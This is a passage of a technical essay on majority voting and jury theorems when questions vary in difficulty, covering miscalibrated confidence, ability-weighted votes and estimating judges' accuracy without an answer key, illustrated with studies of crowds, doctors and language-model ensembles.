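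Other theorems allow dependence directly. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) modelled an opinion leader whom each judge copies with some probability and otherwise ignores. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, showed that when the leader is as accurate as everyone else, the correlation between two judges is the square of that probability. To match the running example, judges with an accuracy of 0.7 would have to copy the leader 44% of the time. They would then be right 83% of the time when the leader is right and 39% of the time when the leader is wrong. A large crowd would therefore reproduce the leader's verdict and be right 70% of the time, no better than one judge. The two earlier ceilings for the same x and ρ were 75% and 80%. If judges copied the leader less than about 29% of the time, each would be right more than half the time even when the leader was wrong, and the ceiling would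 be 100%.

Krishna Ladha's 1992 theorem limits the average correlation between pairs of judges, whatever its source. A lower average correlation reduces the variance of the vote share, which by the Chebyshev argument above limits how often the share can fall below one half. Pivato (2017) proved a more general result in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*. A suitable voting rule finds the correct answer in the limit as long as the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. This condition might hold in a society where each person resembles only a few others. Differences in difficulty violate it, because the covariance between two equally accurate judges is the variance of p(q) however many other judges there are.

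The theorem that fits varying difficulty best is the one in Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*. It replaces a judge's overall accuracy with "specific competence", the accuracy given all the circumstances that affect the judges together, which is p(q) in the notation used here. It needs three assumptions:

- Judges are independent given those circumstances.
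- On any one question, all judges are equally accurate.
- The accuracies meet Eckhardt and Lee's condition, so that 0.7 is at least as common as 0.3, and so on.

From these premises, Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that adding two judges to an odd-sized crowd never lowers the majority's accuracy, and that this accuracy approaches the ceiling derived above as the crowd grows. Their abstract describes large crowds as "fallible but better than small groups". The ceiling is below 100% unless judges are better than chance under all circumstances.

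These premises are much easier to defend than Condorcet's, since independence and competence now concern the same probabilities. The third is still a substantive claim about the mix of questions, and someone who asks a crowd only questions that crowds have gotten wrong before may well violate it. The second also matters because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, adding members who are less accurate than the existing ones can lower the majority's accuracy in all of these theorems.

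The same framework also covers an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes one judge from another. Such an observer should give the same probability to any two patterns of votes that differ only in who cast which vote. Bruno de Finetti proved that the votes of an unlimited supply of such judges can be modeled by drawing one accuracy at random and then having every judge vote independently with that accuracy. Ladha used this result in a second jury theorem in 1993, which Dietrich and Spiekermann generalized. The random accuracy can represent the observer's uncertainty about how good the judges are, rather than anything about the question.

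### Thirty answers from one language model

For human judges, independence given the question is an assumption, but repeated answers from one language model satisfy it by construction if the model produces each answer separately. Fortuna and Bertalanič used this to test the ceiling directly. From up to 90 answers per question, they estimated how often each of 13 models gives each possible answer to the questions in five tests. They then simulated votes by drawing answers at random with these frequencies, and predicted the accuracy of the most popular answer for teams of one to thirty.

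Across 650 combinations of model, test and team size, the predictions differed from the observed accuracy by a mean of 0.48 percentage points and a median of 0.18. Teams smaller than thirty came from separate runs, so for them the fit is a genuine prediction. The largest differences were on a mathematics test where the scoring treated equivalent answers written in different ways as the same, but the simulation did not. Without that test, the mean difference was 0.23 points.

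Increasing the teams from two answers to thirty raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the test. On the grade-school mathematics test, a single answer and the most popular of thirty were each right 34.3% of the time, although at least one of the thirty was right on 54.4% of the questions. The models could produce the correct answer to many questions that the vote got wrong, but on those questions they produced a particular wrong answer more often.

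Fortuna and Bertalanič also proved a limit on what voting can gain or lose:

|ceiling − x| ≤ 2x(1 − x)(1 − ρ)

On a question with accuracy p, a very large crowd changes the chance of a correct answer from p to either 1 or 0. The change is at most the smaller of p and 1 − p, which never exceeds 2p(1 − p). Averaged over all questions, p(1 − p) is x(1 − x) minus the variance of p(q), which equals x(1 − x)(1 − ρ). Voting can therefore change average accuracy by at most 2x(1 − x)(1 − ρ), which is almost nothing when ρ is close to 1. The bound is far from tight in the running example, where it is 34 points and the actual gain is 5. It held for all 65 pairs of model and test, and the models achieved only 11% to 21% of it on average. The proof covers questions with two options, and the finding that the bound also held on tests with many possible answers is empirical.

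Lowering ρ does not by itself raise the ceiling. Fortuna and Bertalanič varied one model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. At higher temperatures the correlation fell, and the chance that at least one of thirty answers was right rose by 8 to 14 points. The accuracy of the most popular answer stayed within 2.3 points of a single answer's, because the added variety was mostly new wrong answers. Voting over thirty answers instead of using one raised accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points for the two models that reasoned before answering, and changed it by at most a point for the other eleven.

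Letting the models read one another's answers and revise their own helped much more. On grade-school mathematics, it added 26.5 points when each model read one other answer and 26.6 points when each read 29. Since the gain hardly depended on team size, much of it probably came from the chance to reason before settling on an answer, but the experiment did not test models revising alone.

The ceiling applies to counting votes, and a method that examines the reasons behind the votes can exceed it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests such a method on questions that most of a group of models got wrong but at least one got right. Majority voting scores zero on these by definition. The method finds the steps where the models' arguments diverge and has another model compare the competing steps. It recovered the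 correct answer in 65% of such cases on grade-school mathematics and 82% on a set of competition problems. Over all questions, including the many where the majority was already right, it improved on majority voting by about three points on average.

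## Why multiplied probabilities give wrong confidence and wrong weights

The accuracy ceiling describes how often a majority is right over a whole set of questions. Someone with the votes on a single question instead needs the probability that the winning answer is correct. The product-form likelihood gives an estimate of this probability, but the estimate is usually too high when questions differ in difficulty.

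### Confidence in one vote

In the running example, each judge has an accuracy of 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones. Suppose seven of nine judges vote A and two vote B. The judges are independent on any one question, so we can compute the probability of these votes for each kind of question and average the results.

If A is correct, the probability of these votes is 0.9^7 × 0.1^2 = 0.00478 on an easy question and 0.5^9 = 0.00195 on a hard one, and the average is 0.00337. If B is correct, the probability is practically zero on an easy question and again 0.00195 on a hard one, and the average is 0.00098. The odds in favor of A are therefore about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77.5%. The product form uses the average accuracy of 0.7 for every question, which gives odds of (0.7/0.3)^5, or 69 to 1, and a probability of 98.6%.

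The same calculation for every possible vote gives:

| Vote | How often it occurs | Confidence from the product form | Actual chance that the majority is right | Chance that the question is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 20% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 1% |
| 8–1 | 21% | 99.7% | 95.8% | 8% |
| 7–2 | 16% | 98.6% | 77.5% | 45% |
| 6–3 | 19% | 92.7% | 56.0% | 88% |
| 5–4 | 25% | 70.0% | 50.7% | 98% |

The last column explains the gap. A split vote is evidence that the question is hard. Nine judges who are each right 90% of the time split 5–4 on fewer than 1% of questions, while nine who are guessing do so on 49%. After a 5–4 vote the question is almost certainly hard, and on a hard question the votes carry no information. The product form leaves out this inference because it assumes that each judge errs 30% of the time on every question. Under that assumption, two dissenters out of nine are about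 what one would expect.

Over all questions, the product form gives an average confidence of 91%, but the majority is right only 75% of the time. Suppose a clinic accepts any majority diagnosis with a confidence of at least 90% and sends the rest to a specialist. With the product form, it would accept every vote of 6–3 or better, which is three quarters of the cases, and 17% of the accepted diagnoses would be wrong. With the correct probabilities, it would accept only votes of 8–1 and 9–0, and about 2% of the accepted diagnoses would be wrong.

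The majority answer is still the best choice in every row. On an easy question, a pattern with more votes for A than for B is more probable if A is correct than if B is. On a hard question, the pattern is equally probable either way. Averaging over the two kinds of question cannot reverse this, however common each kind is. The argument works for any set of questions on which the judges are as accurate as one another and never worse than a coin toss. For such sets, ignoring difficulty distorts only the confidence.

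### Why the size of the crowd matters

Under the product form, confidence in a majority depends only on its lead, not on how many judges voted. List (2004) reassessed this result of Condorcet's in *On the significance of the absolute margin*.

When questions vary in difficulty, the chance that the majority is right depends on the size of the crowd as well as the lead. In the running example, the product form puts this chance at 98.6% for any vote with a lead of five. The actual chance is 95% for a vote of 5–0, 78% for 7–2 and 50% for 52–47. A large crowd almost never splits as evenly as 52–47 on an easy question.

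When the uncertainty is about the jurors instead of the questions, confidence again depends on the size of the jury as well as the margin. Romeijn and Atkinson show this in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, where they start with every level of competence equally probable and update these probabilities after the vote. A narrow vote in a large jury suggests that the jurors are not very competent, much as it suggests a hard question when difficulty is uncertain.

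In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) study what a user can infer from the votes of several AI advisers. For fourteen independent advisers with an accuracy of 0.7, the majority is right 93.8% of the time before the votes are known and 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote. They conclude that trusting the majority less after a narrow split can be reasonable. The case for this is much stronger when difficulty varies, because the majority in an 8–6 vote is then right 50.2% of the time in the running example.

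The overall frequency of splits is a poor guide to difficulty, because a set of questions can produce fewer splits and still have more wrong majorities. Sasahara and colleagues compare a uniform set, in which every question has an accuracy of 0.7, with an equal mix of questions at 0.51 and 0.89. They count a vote as split if each side has at least two advisers. Fourteen advisers split on 95% of the questions in the uniform set and 73% in the mixed set, but the majority is right on 94% of the uniform set and 76% of the mixed set.

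### When the choice is wrong too

If judges differ in accuracy, ignoring difficulty can also change which answer wins. To show this we need a rule for how a judge's accuracy varies from question to question. Ai and colleagues use a logistic formula:

p_i(q) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × β_i))

Here β_i is the ability of judge i and α is the easiness of question q. When α is zero, every judge guesses. As α grows, the accuracy of every judge with positive ability approaches 1, and it rises faster for more able judges. The logarithm of a judge's odds of being right is α × β_i.

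The formula comes from *Whose Vote Should Count More*, by Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, who used it to combine image labels from strangers on the internet. They use the letters the other way round, with α for the labeler's expertise and β for the image's easiness. They trace the idea to the theory of standardized tests, which estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

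Suppose one judge has an ability of 3 and two others have an ability of 1. Half the questions have an easiness of 0 and half an easiness of 2. Everyone guesses on the first half. On the second half, the strong judge is right 99.8% of the time and each weak judge 88.1% of the time. Across all questions, their average accuracies are 74.9% and 69.0%.

Now the strong judge votes A and the two weak judges vote B. The log-odds weights from average accuracy are 1.09 for the strong judge and 0.80 for each weak one. Together the weak judges have 1.60, so B wins, with a probability of 63%. The correct calculation averages over the two kinds of question:

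| | If A is correct | If B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easiness 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Easiness 2 | 0.998 × 0.119 × 0.119 = 0.0142 | 0.0025 × 0.881 × 0.881 = 0.0019 |
| Average | 0.0696 | 0.0635 |

The probability that A is correct is 0.0696/(0.0696 + 0.0635), or 52%. On questions with an easiness of 0, the odds are even. On the others, they are 7.4 to 1 in favor of the strong judge's answer over the pair's.

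The error comes from averaging accuracy before taking the logarithm. On the easier questions, the strong judge's log-odds are three times those of a weak judge. Including an equal number of questions on which everyone guesses pulls each judge's average accuracy toward one half and reduces the ratio of the weights to about 1.4. No judge's average accuracy can exceed 75% in this set, so even a judge who never made a mistake on the easier questions would have a weight of only 1.10, and the two weak judges would still outvote that judge.

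Using the wrong weights lowers accuracy only slightly here, from 74.9% to 74.3% over the whole set. The strong judge and the pair disagree on 13% of the questions, and on almost all of those everyone is guessing.

Wrong weights can do more harm when weak judges greatly outnumber strong ones. Whitehill and colleagues simulated fifty labelers and a thousand images, half easy and half hard. Every labeler was right on every easy image. On hard images, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad labelers 54%. Their average accuracies were therefore 97.5% and 77%, and log-odds weights based on those averages count one good labeler as much as three bad ones. But the weights only matter on the hard images, where one good labeler should count as much as eighteen bad ones.

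Whitehill and colleagues compared three methods on these labels without giving any of them the correct answers. Majority voting got 11.2% of the images wrong. An older method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates each labeler's ability but ignores difficulty, got 8.4% wrong, and their own method, which estimates both, got 4.5% wrong. They give the ratio of good labelers to bad as 25 to 1, but the reported error rates fit a ratio of 1 to 25, because a majority vote among mostly good labelers would almost never be wrong.

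### Weights that work at every level of difficulty

In the logistic formula, easiness multiplies every judge's log-odds by the same number. This suggests weighting each judge's vote by their ability β, and Ai and colleagues prove that no rule based on the votes does better, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions.

Their theorem covers questions with K options, listed in random order. On a question with easiness α, judge i chooses the correct option with probability e^(αβ_i)/(K − 1 + e^(αβ_i)) and each wrong option with probability 1/(K − 1 + e^(αβ_i)). For two options, this is the formula above. Given the question, the judges answer independently.

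Suppose that option s is correct, and let W_s be the sum of the abilities of the judges who chose it. Each of these judges contributes a factor with e^(αβ_i) on top, and every other judge contributes a factor with 1 on top. Multiplying the factors gives

P(votes | s is correct, α) = e^(αW_s) / D(α)

where D(α) is the product of K − 1 + e^(αβ_i) over all the judges. D(α) does not depend on which option is correct. For any positive α, the probability is therefore highest for the option with the largest W_s, and when α is zero it is the same for every option.

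We do not know α, so we average this expression over the distribution of easiness in the set. An option that has the highest probability at every value of α also has the highest average. Since all options were equally likely before the vote, the option with the largest total ability is the most probable.

In the example, the strong judge's 3 correctly outweighs the pair's combined 2. But the theorem determines only which answer to choose. The probability that this answer is correct depends on the mix of questions. It is 52% when half the questions have an easiness of 0, and would be 88% if they all had an easiness of 2.

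The theorem also helps in choosing which judges to ask. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that if language models err independently, the best group of k models is the k most accurate. They attribute this rule's failures in practice to correlated errors. But the rule still holds when the correlation comes only from shared easiness. For two-option questions, the theorem of Turkmen and colleagues implies that the k most able judges are the best group at every level of easiness, and ability weights make the best use of their votes without knowing the level. The rule fails when some judges share errors that others do not. In a medical question that Turkmen and colleagues give as an example, a group of models from different developers with an average accuracy of 72% answered correctly, while a group of mostly GPT models averaging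 81% answered incorrectly.

### Where the theorem fails

The proof needs a single easiness value that applies to all judges. The historians and chemists described earlier do not fit this, because their accuracy is 0.9 in their own subject and 0.5 in the other. Suppose a historian votes A and two chemists vote B. If the question is about history, A has a 90% chance of being correct. If it is about chemistry, B has a 99% chance. The historian should outweigh the two chemists only on the history question, so no fixed set of weights is right for both. An organizer who can see what the question is about could use separate weights for each subject.

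Easiness, α, must also never be negative. If it were, able judges would be wrong more often than right, as happens on misleading questions. Whitehill and colleagues build this restriction into their model, so a labeler has a 50% chance of being right on even the most difficult image. If α can be negative, a larger total ability makes an option less probable on some questions, so the option with the largest total is no longer best at every α and may not be best on average.

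In the set with misleading questions, accuracy is 0.8 on four fifths of the questions and 0.3 on the rest. All judges are equally able, so weighting them by ability is the same as majority voting. With nine judges, the majority answer is always the more probable one, although a unanimous vote is right only 93% of the time. With 101 judges, the minority answer is more probable whenever the majority has 73 votes or fewer. If 71 judges vote for A and 30 for B, for example, B is correct with a probability of 79%. About 81 judges should choose the correct answer on an ordinary question, and about 71 should choose the wrong answer on a misleading one, so a 71–30 split is more likely to come from a misleading question. Using this rule requires knowing the accuracy on each kind of question almost exactly, and people rarely do.

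Another condition is that all wrong options must be equally tempting. On questions with more than two options, agreement is strong evidence if wrong votes spread evenly, because they then seldom coincide. It is much weaker evidence if all the wrong votes go to one attractive option. Suppose all questions have four options and are equally difficult. A judge who is right 80% of the time votes A, and two who are right 60% of the time vote B. If wrong votes spread evenly, B is the most probable answer, at 59%. If every question has one attractive wrong option that takes all the wrong votes, A is the most probable answer, at 64%.

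Ai and colleagues checked how much this matters with four language models on a large multiple-choice test with four options per question. They selected the 13,886 questions on which at least two models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting got 17.2% of these right, and log-odds weights estimated without an answer key got 24.8%. The weights helped even though the assumption was clearly false. But keeping only questions on which models shared an error guarantees poor results, and 24.8% is no better than choosing at random. The experiment used weights based on average accuracy, so it did not test the ability weights.

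Finally, the options must be equally likely before the vote. Suppose A starts out three times as probable as B, and the judges who vote B have a total ability one unit higher than those who vote A. If the easiness is 0, the votes carry no information and A remains the better choice. If it is 2, the votes favor B by 7.4 to 1, enough to overturn the initial odds. So the best answer depends on the question's difficulty. Shuffling the options does not help, because a rare disease is less likely than its absence whatever order they are listed in.

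### Unanimous mistakes

People tend to find unanimity especially convincing, and multiplying probabilities makes a unanimous error look almost impossible. If fourteen judges with an accuracy of 0.7 make independent errors, they are all wrong about once in twenty million questions. Sasahara and colleagues simulated what happens when the errors are correlated. For each question, every judge received a hidden random score, made up of a part shared by all the judges and a part unique to that judge. The judge answered correctly if the score fell below a cutoff, which was set to keep each judge's average accuracy at 0.7. The latent correlation is the share of the score's variance that comes from the shared part.

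All fourteen were wrong on about one question in 2,000 when the latent correlation was 0.2, and on about one in 66 when it was 0.5. These correlations describe the hidden scores, so they are not comparable with the ρ in earlier sections. The corresponding error correlations are about 0.12 and 0.32.

The common part of the score plays the same role as difficulty, since the judges are independent once it is fixed. It can also push accuracy below one half, which makes some of the simulated questions misleading (12% at the lower correlation and 23% at the higher one). Misleading questions cause most of the unanimous errors. In the running example, which has no misleading questions, all fourteen judges are wrong on one question in 33,000, more than 600 times as often as independence would predict. In the set with misleading questions, which has the same average accuracy and error correlation (0.19),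 they are all wrong on one in 740.

In this model, the error rate of a majority vote among very many judges equals the share of misleading questions. If each judge has average accuracy x and the latent correlation is ρ, this rate is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(x)/√ρ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Turkmen and colleagues prove that when errors are correlated in the same way whichever answer is correct, even the best possible rule for combining the votes cannot have a lower error rate.

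Unanimity can be weaker evidence than a vote with one dissenter. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that this can happen when a committee votes to approve or reject proposals and its errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Suppose that half of all proposals are good, a fifth of the bad ones are deceptive, and nine judges vote independently on each proposal. Each judge approves a good proposal with a probability of 0.75, a deceptive one with a probability of 0.95, and any other bad one with a probability of 0.075. If eight of the nine judges approve, the proposal is good with a probability of 79%. If all nine approve, the probability is only 37%, because deceptive proposals are much more likely than good ones to get unanimous approval.

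### What modelling the dependence gains in practice

Li and Hai also measured how much a committee's decisions improve when its organizers account for correlated errors. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which approved or rejected items in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, finding errors in mathematical solutions, reviewing computer programs and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Every model voted on each item four times, once at temperature zero and three times with some randomness.

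A committee approves an item if at least k of its n members do. Majority voting sets k at just over half of n, which is a poor choice if approving a bad item is much worse than rejecting a good one, or the reverse. Li and Hai therefore measured the loss of each threshold as the share of good items rejected plus κ times the share of bad items approved. The factor κ combines how common bad items are with how harmful it is to approve one, and they tried values from 0.25 to 4.

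They used half the items to estimate how often each model approves good and bad items and how strongly the models' errors are correlated. From these estimates they predicted each committee's loss at every threshold and chose the threshold with the lowest predicted loss. They then measured the actual losses on the other half. To isolate the effect of correlation, they repeated the procedure with all correlations set to zero.

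Assuming independence led to much worse predictions of loss. The typical error was 0.193, on a scale where rejecting every item costs 1, compared with 0.088 when the predictions included the correlations. The effect on decisions was much smaller:

| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| Best threshold, with correlations | 50.77 |

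Choosing a threshold that suits the costs accounted for 82% of the total improvement, even under the false assumption of independence. Modelling the correlations reduced the loss by a further 1.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 2.33. The two methods chose the same threshold in 59% of cases. A threshold is a whole number, so fairly large errors in the predicted probabilities often leave it unchanged.

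Among open-weight models from different families, the average latent correlation was about 0.6. For a model with an accuracy of 0.8, correlations in the range Li and Hai measured would leave between 21% and 90% of its error in place, no matter how many equally accurate models were added. A better threshold can't remove this part of the error, which limits what any method of counting these votes could gain.

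The small benefit is an average over the study's tasks, models and committees, and it is based on rough estimates. Some models approved or rejected nearly everything, so their correlations with other models can't be estimated reliably, and about three quarters of the estimated correlation matrices had to be adjusted to make them mathematically consistent. The average also includes committees made up of three answers from the same model, whose errors were almost perfectly correlated. For these committees, the threshold chosen using correlations improved on simple majority by only 2%, compared with 20% for committees that included different models.

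## Estimating accuracy and difficulty without an answer key

The calculations so far took each judge's accuracy as known, but often there is no answer key to measure it with. A company pays strangers to label images because it has no labels, and several doctors may read the same scans without a biopsy to show who was right. The organizer then has to estimate the judges' accuracy from their votes alone. The standard method assumes that the votes are independent given the true answer, and it usually overestimates the judges' accuracy when questions differ in difficulty.

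### The Dawid–Skene model

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the method in 1979. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) explains its general form, in which each judge has a table of probabilities with one row for each possible correct answer. Each row gives the probability that the judge chooses each option when that row's answer is correct. With two options, the table contains two free numbers. For a doctor looking for a disease, these are the sensitivity, the probability of detecting the disease in someone who has it, and the specificity, the probability of ruling it out in someone who does not. With five options, the table contains twenty free numbers, too many to estimate from a small set of votes. Researchers therefore often use a simpler version, which gives each judge a single accuracy x_i and spreads wrong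 votes evenly over the wrong options.

Both versions use the product-form likelihood. Someone who knew the accuracies could compute the probable answers, and someone who knew the answers could compute the accuracies. Dawid and Skene alternate between the two:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a provisional key.
2. Score every judge against the key. An answer that is 80% likely to be correct counts as 0.8 of a correct answer.
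3. Put these accuracies into the product-form likelihood and compute a new probability for each possible answer to each question. These probabilities are the new key.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This procedure is an example of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. No round can lower the probability of the observed votes under the model, but it may settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall, so the starting point matters.

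The procedure can work without a key because accurate judges agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. Define a judge's edge as 2x − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, a little algebra gives

2 × (probability that they agree) − 1 = (edge of judge i) × (edge of judge j)

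Suppose that judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The products of their edges are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of judge 1's edge, 0.64, so the edge is 0.8 and judge 1's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (Mandal, Kong and colleagues, 2023) uses a method of this kind, which picks the most informative two other judges to compare each judge with.

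Agreement doesn't show which side is right. If we replaced every accuracy x with 1 − x and reversed every correct answer, the votes would have the same probabilities. Every method in this section needs an assumption that rules out the reversed solution, usually that the judges are better than chance on average.

### Why agreement overstates accuracy

When difficulty varies, the formula for agreement holds on each question separately, with the edge 2p_i(q) − 1 in place of 2x_i − 1. Agreement over the whole set therefore gives the average product of two judges' edges. If the two judges are as accurate as each other on every question, this is the average squared edge. Its square root is the root mean square of 2p − 1, which is larger than the mean unless the edge is the same on every question.

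In the running example, the edge is 0.8 on the easy half of the questions and 0 on the hard half. Two judges agree on 82% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. An analyst who assumes independence given the true answer infers a squared edge of 0.32, an edge of 0.57 and an accuracy of 78%. The judges are actually right 70% of the time. In general, the inferred accuracy is

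½ + ½ √((2x − 1)² + 4 Var(p))

so the overestimate grows with the same variance that produces the error correlation. In an extreme case, judges have an accuracy of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half. They are right half the time, but agree so often that they seem to be right 90% of the time.

Judges who find different questions hard can seem less accurate than they are when accuracy is estimated from their agreement. The historian and the chemist from the earlier example are each right 70% of the time but agree on only half the questions, as often as two people tossing coins would.

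The alternating procedure uses all the votes on a question at once, so its estimate depends on the number of judges. With three judges in the running example and a long series of questions, it gives the same 78%. With nine, scoring the judges against the majority gives an accuracy of 77% in the first round, and the estimate settles at 76%. With about a hundred it is 72%, and it approaches the true 70% as the crowd grows further. The majority of a very large crowd is right on every easy question. On a hard question, the majority falls on either side almost at random, and half the judges agree with it, which matches their 50% accuracy on such questions.

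Adding judges does not improve the accuracy estimate when some questions are misleading. The earlier set that includes such questions has the same average accuracy and variance as the running example, so the estimate from agreement is again 78%. It stays at 78% with any number of judges, because the procedure counts the majority's wrong answers as correct.

Overestimating the judges' accuracy makes the confidence in each answer even less reliable. In a 7–2 vote, the product form gives the majority a 99.7% chance of being right with an estimated accuracy of 76%, and a 98.6% chance with the true average of 70%. The actual chance is 77.5%.

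With nine judges, the pattern of votes gives the error away. The table compares the running example with the votes that the fitted Dawid–Skene model predicts:

| Vote | How often it occurs | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 20% | 8% |
| 8–1 | 21% | 24% |
| 7–2 | 16% | 30% |
| 6–3 | 19% | 23% |
| 5–4 | 25% | 14% |

Nine judges who were each 76% accurate on every question would usually split about 7–2. Real votes on a mixture of easy and hard questions are more often unanimous and more often close, a difference that can be observed without an answer key.

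### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate several imperfect tests for a disease without a definitive test to compare them with. Disease severity plays the role of difficulty, since every test tends to detect severe cases and miss mild ones.

Suppose that 1,000 people in a population have a disease, half of them severely. Two tests each detect 90% of the severe cases and 50% of the mild ones, and neither gives false positives. Each test finds 700 people, and 530 people test positive on both. A researcher who assumes that the tests are independent among the sick would estimate the second test's sensitivity at 76%, because it caught 530 of the 700 cases the first test found. Dividing 700 by 76% gives an estimate of about 925 sick people. The true sensitivity is 70%, and the estimate is about 75 people too low because mild cases are overrepresented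 among those that neither test found.

Vacek showed in 1985 that ignoring this kind of dependence leads researchers to underestimate the tests' error rates. In 1996 Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed giving each patient a hidden score, drawn from a normal distribution, that affects the results of all the tests, so results can be correlated even among patients who all have the disease. But Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that with only a few tests, several models of the dependence may fit the results about equally well while giving different estimates of accuracy.

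Three equally accurate judges can only be unanimous or split 2–1. In the three-judge version of the running example, they are unanimous on 49% of the questions, and the majority is right on 74%. In the set with misleading questions, they are also unanimous on 49%, but the majority is right on 76%. If every question has an accuracy of 78%, they are again unanimous on 49%, but the majority is right on 88%. Since the votes look the same in all three cases, no method can tell from them which case applies, however many questions the judges answer.

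### Giving each question its own easiness

The GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties) method of Whitehill and colleagues estimates the answers together with the ability β_i and easiness α_q in the logistic formula from the previous section.

The fitting alternates as in Dawid–Skene. Given the current abilities and easiness values, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each answer is correct. With these probabilities fixed, the procedure looks for better abilities and easiness values. No simple formula gives the best ones, so it moves them in small steps in the direction that makes the votes more probable. For each vote, the size of the step depends on

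(current probability that the vote is correct) − (accuracy that the model predicts for this judge on this question)

To update a judge's ability, the procedure multiplies this difference by the question's easiness for each of the judge's votes and adds up the results. Doing better than predicted raises a judge's estimated ability, and raises it more on easy questions. To update a question's easiness, the procedure multiplies the difference for each vote on it by that judge's ability and adds up the results. If strong judges disagree with the probable answer, the question is rated harder.

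When equally able judges split almost evenly, the method gives the question a low easiness and its answer a probability near one half, as it should. The method cannot determine the scale of ability and easiness, because doubling every ability and halving every easiness leaves all the predictions unchanged. Whitehill and colleagues fix the scale by specifying in advance which values are plausible.

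Each new question adds an easiness value to estimate, and nearly all the evidence about that value comes from the votes on that question. Collecting votes on more questions therefore improves the estimates of ability but adds little information about the easiness of any one question. With three votes per question, the easiness estimates depend heavily on the assumptions about which values are plausible. Easiness is never negative in GLAD, so the method can only treat a misleading question as an ordinary one on which the majority is right.

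*Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing* (Jeong and Chung, 2023) models a different kind of difficulty, in which people confuse the correct answer with one particular wrong option. A judge either chooses between these two answers or picks at random from all the options. The judge's skill is the probability of choosing between the two, and the question's difficulty determines how often that choice is correct. In one public dataset with five options per question, the two most popular answers to each question received 80% of the votes.

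Jeong and Chung object that Dawid–Skene attributes this confusion to the judges and so underestimates their skill. Their objection is compatible with the overestimate of accuracy described above, because their definition of skill leaves out errors due to confusion. Suppose that judges always narrow five options down to the two plausible ones and then choose correctly 60% of the time. Their skill is perfect, but their accuracy is 60%. Two such judges agree 52% of the time. An analyst who assumes that wrong votes spread evenly would infer an accuracy of 71%, which is below the judges' skill but above their actual accuracy. Jeong and Chung's model requires the correct answer to be the more popular of the two, so it also excludes misleading questions.

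### Sending more judges to hard questions

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, study a model that is simple enough to show how many votes a set of questions needs. A question with two options looks to any judge like its correct answer with probability c. Judge i then reports this impression with probability r_i and the opposite answer otherwise. The judge's accuracy is

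p_i(q) = c × r_i + (1 − c) × (1 − r_i)

and the edge is the product (2c − 1) × (2r_i − 1). The first factor measures how clear the question is and the second how reliable the judge is. If c is 0.75, for example, a judge with a reliability of 0.9 has an edge of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and an accuracy of 70%. Dawid–Skene with one accuracy per judge is the special case in which every question is perfectly clear.

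The number of votes needed to answer a question with a given reliability is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the edge, so halving a question's clarity quadruples the votes it needs. An organizer who must fix the number of votes in advance and cannot tell which questions are harder has to give every question as many votes as the hardest one needs. An organizer who can assign judges after seeing earlier votes needs only the average number of votes per question. Khetan and Oh prove that, apart from constant factors, no method can do better in either case.

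Their adaptive method works in rounds. Each question first gets a few votes, and an algorithm similar to the Dawid–Skene procedure uses them to compute a confidence score. It weights each judge by how often the judge agrees with the weighted vote of the others. Questions with a clear score receive a final answer, and the rest go to new judges in the next round, which collects more votes per question.

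In one simulation, 30% of the judges always reported their impression and the rest guessed. Equal numbers of questions had clarities of 1, ½ and ¼, so they needed votes in the ratio 1 to 4 to 16. The average of these is 7 and the maximum is 16, so the adaptive method should need 7/16 as many votes as a method that gives every question the same number. To reach an error rate of 0.2%, it used 180 votes per question instead of 360, close to the predicted 158. When three quarters of the questions were perfectly clear, the predicted ratio fell to about one fifth. Earlier work had shown that adaptive assignment brings almost no benefit under the Dawid–Skene model, where all questions are equally difficult, although organizers who used it in practice had reported large gains.

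These results depend on strong assumptions. The proof for the adaptive method assumes the average clarity of the remaining questions is known exactly, although the simulations estimate it from the votes. The organizer must also know roughly how many questions are at each level of clarity. If some questions have no clarity at all, like the hard half of the running example, no finite number of votes is enough for them, and an organizer who sets no limit on votes per question would spend the whole budget on them.

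Khetan and Oh define the correct answer as the one most of the crowd would choose, so their model excludes misleading questions, which most people get wrong. In practice, a question with an accuracy of 0.45 gets extra votes just as one with an accuracy of 0.55 does, but on the 0.45 question those votes make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Ranking judges and questions

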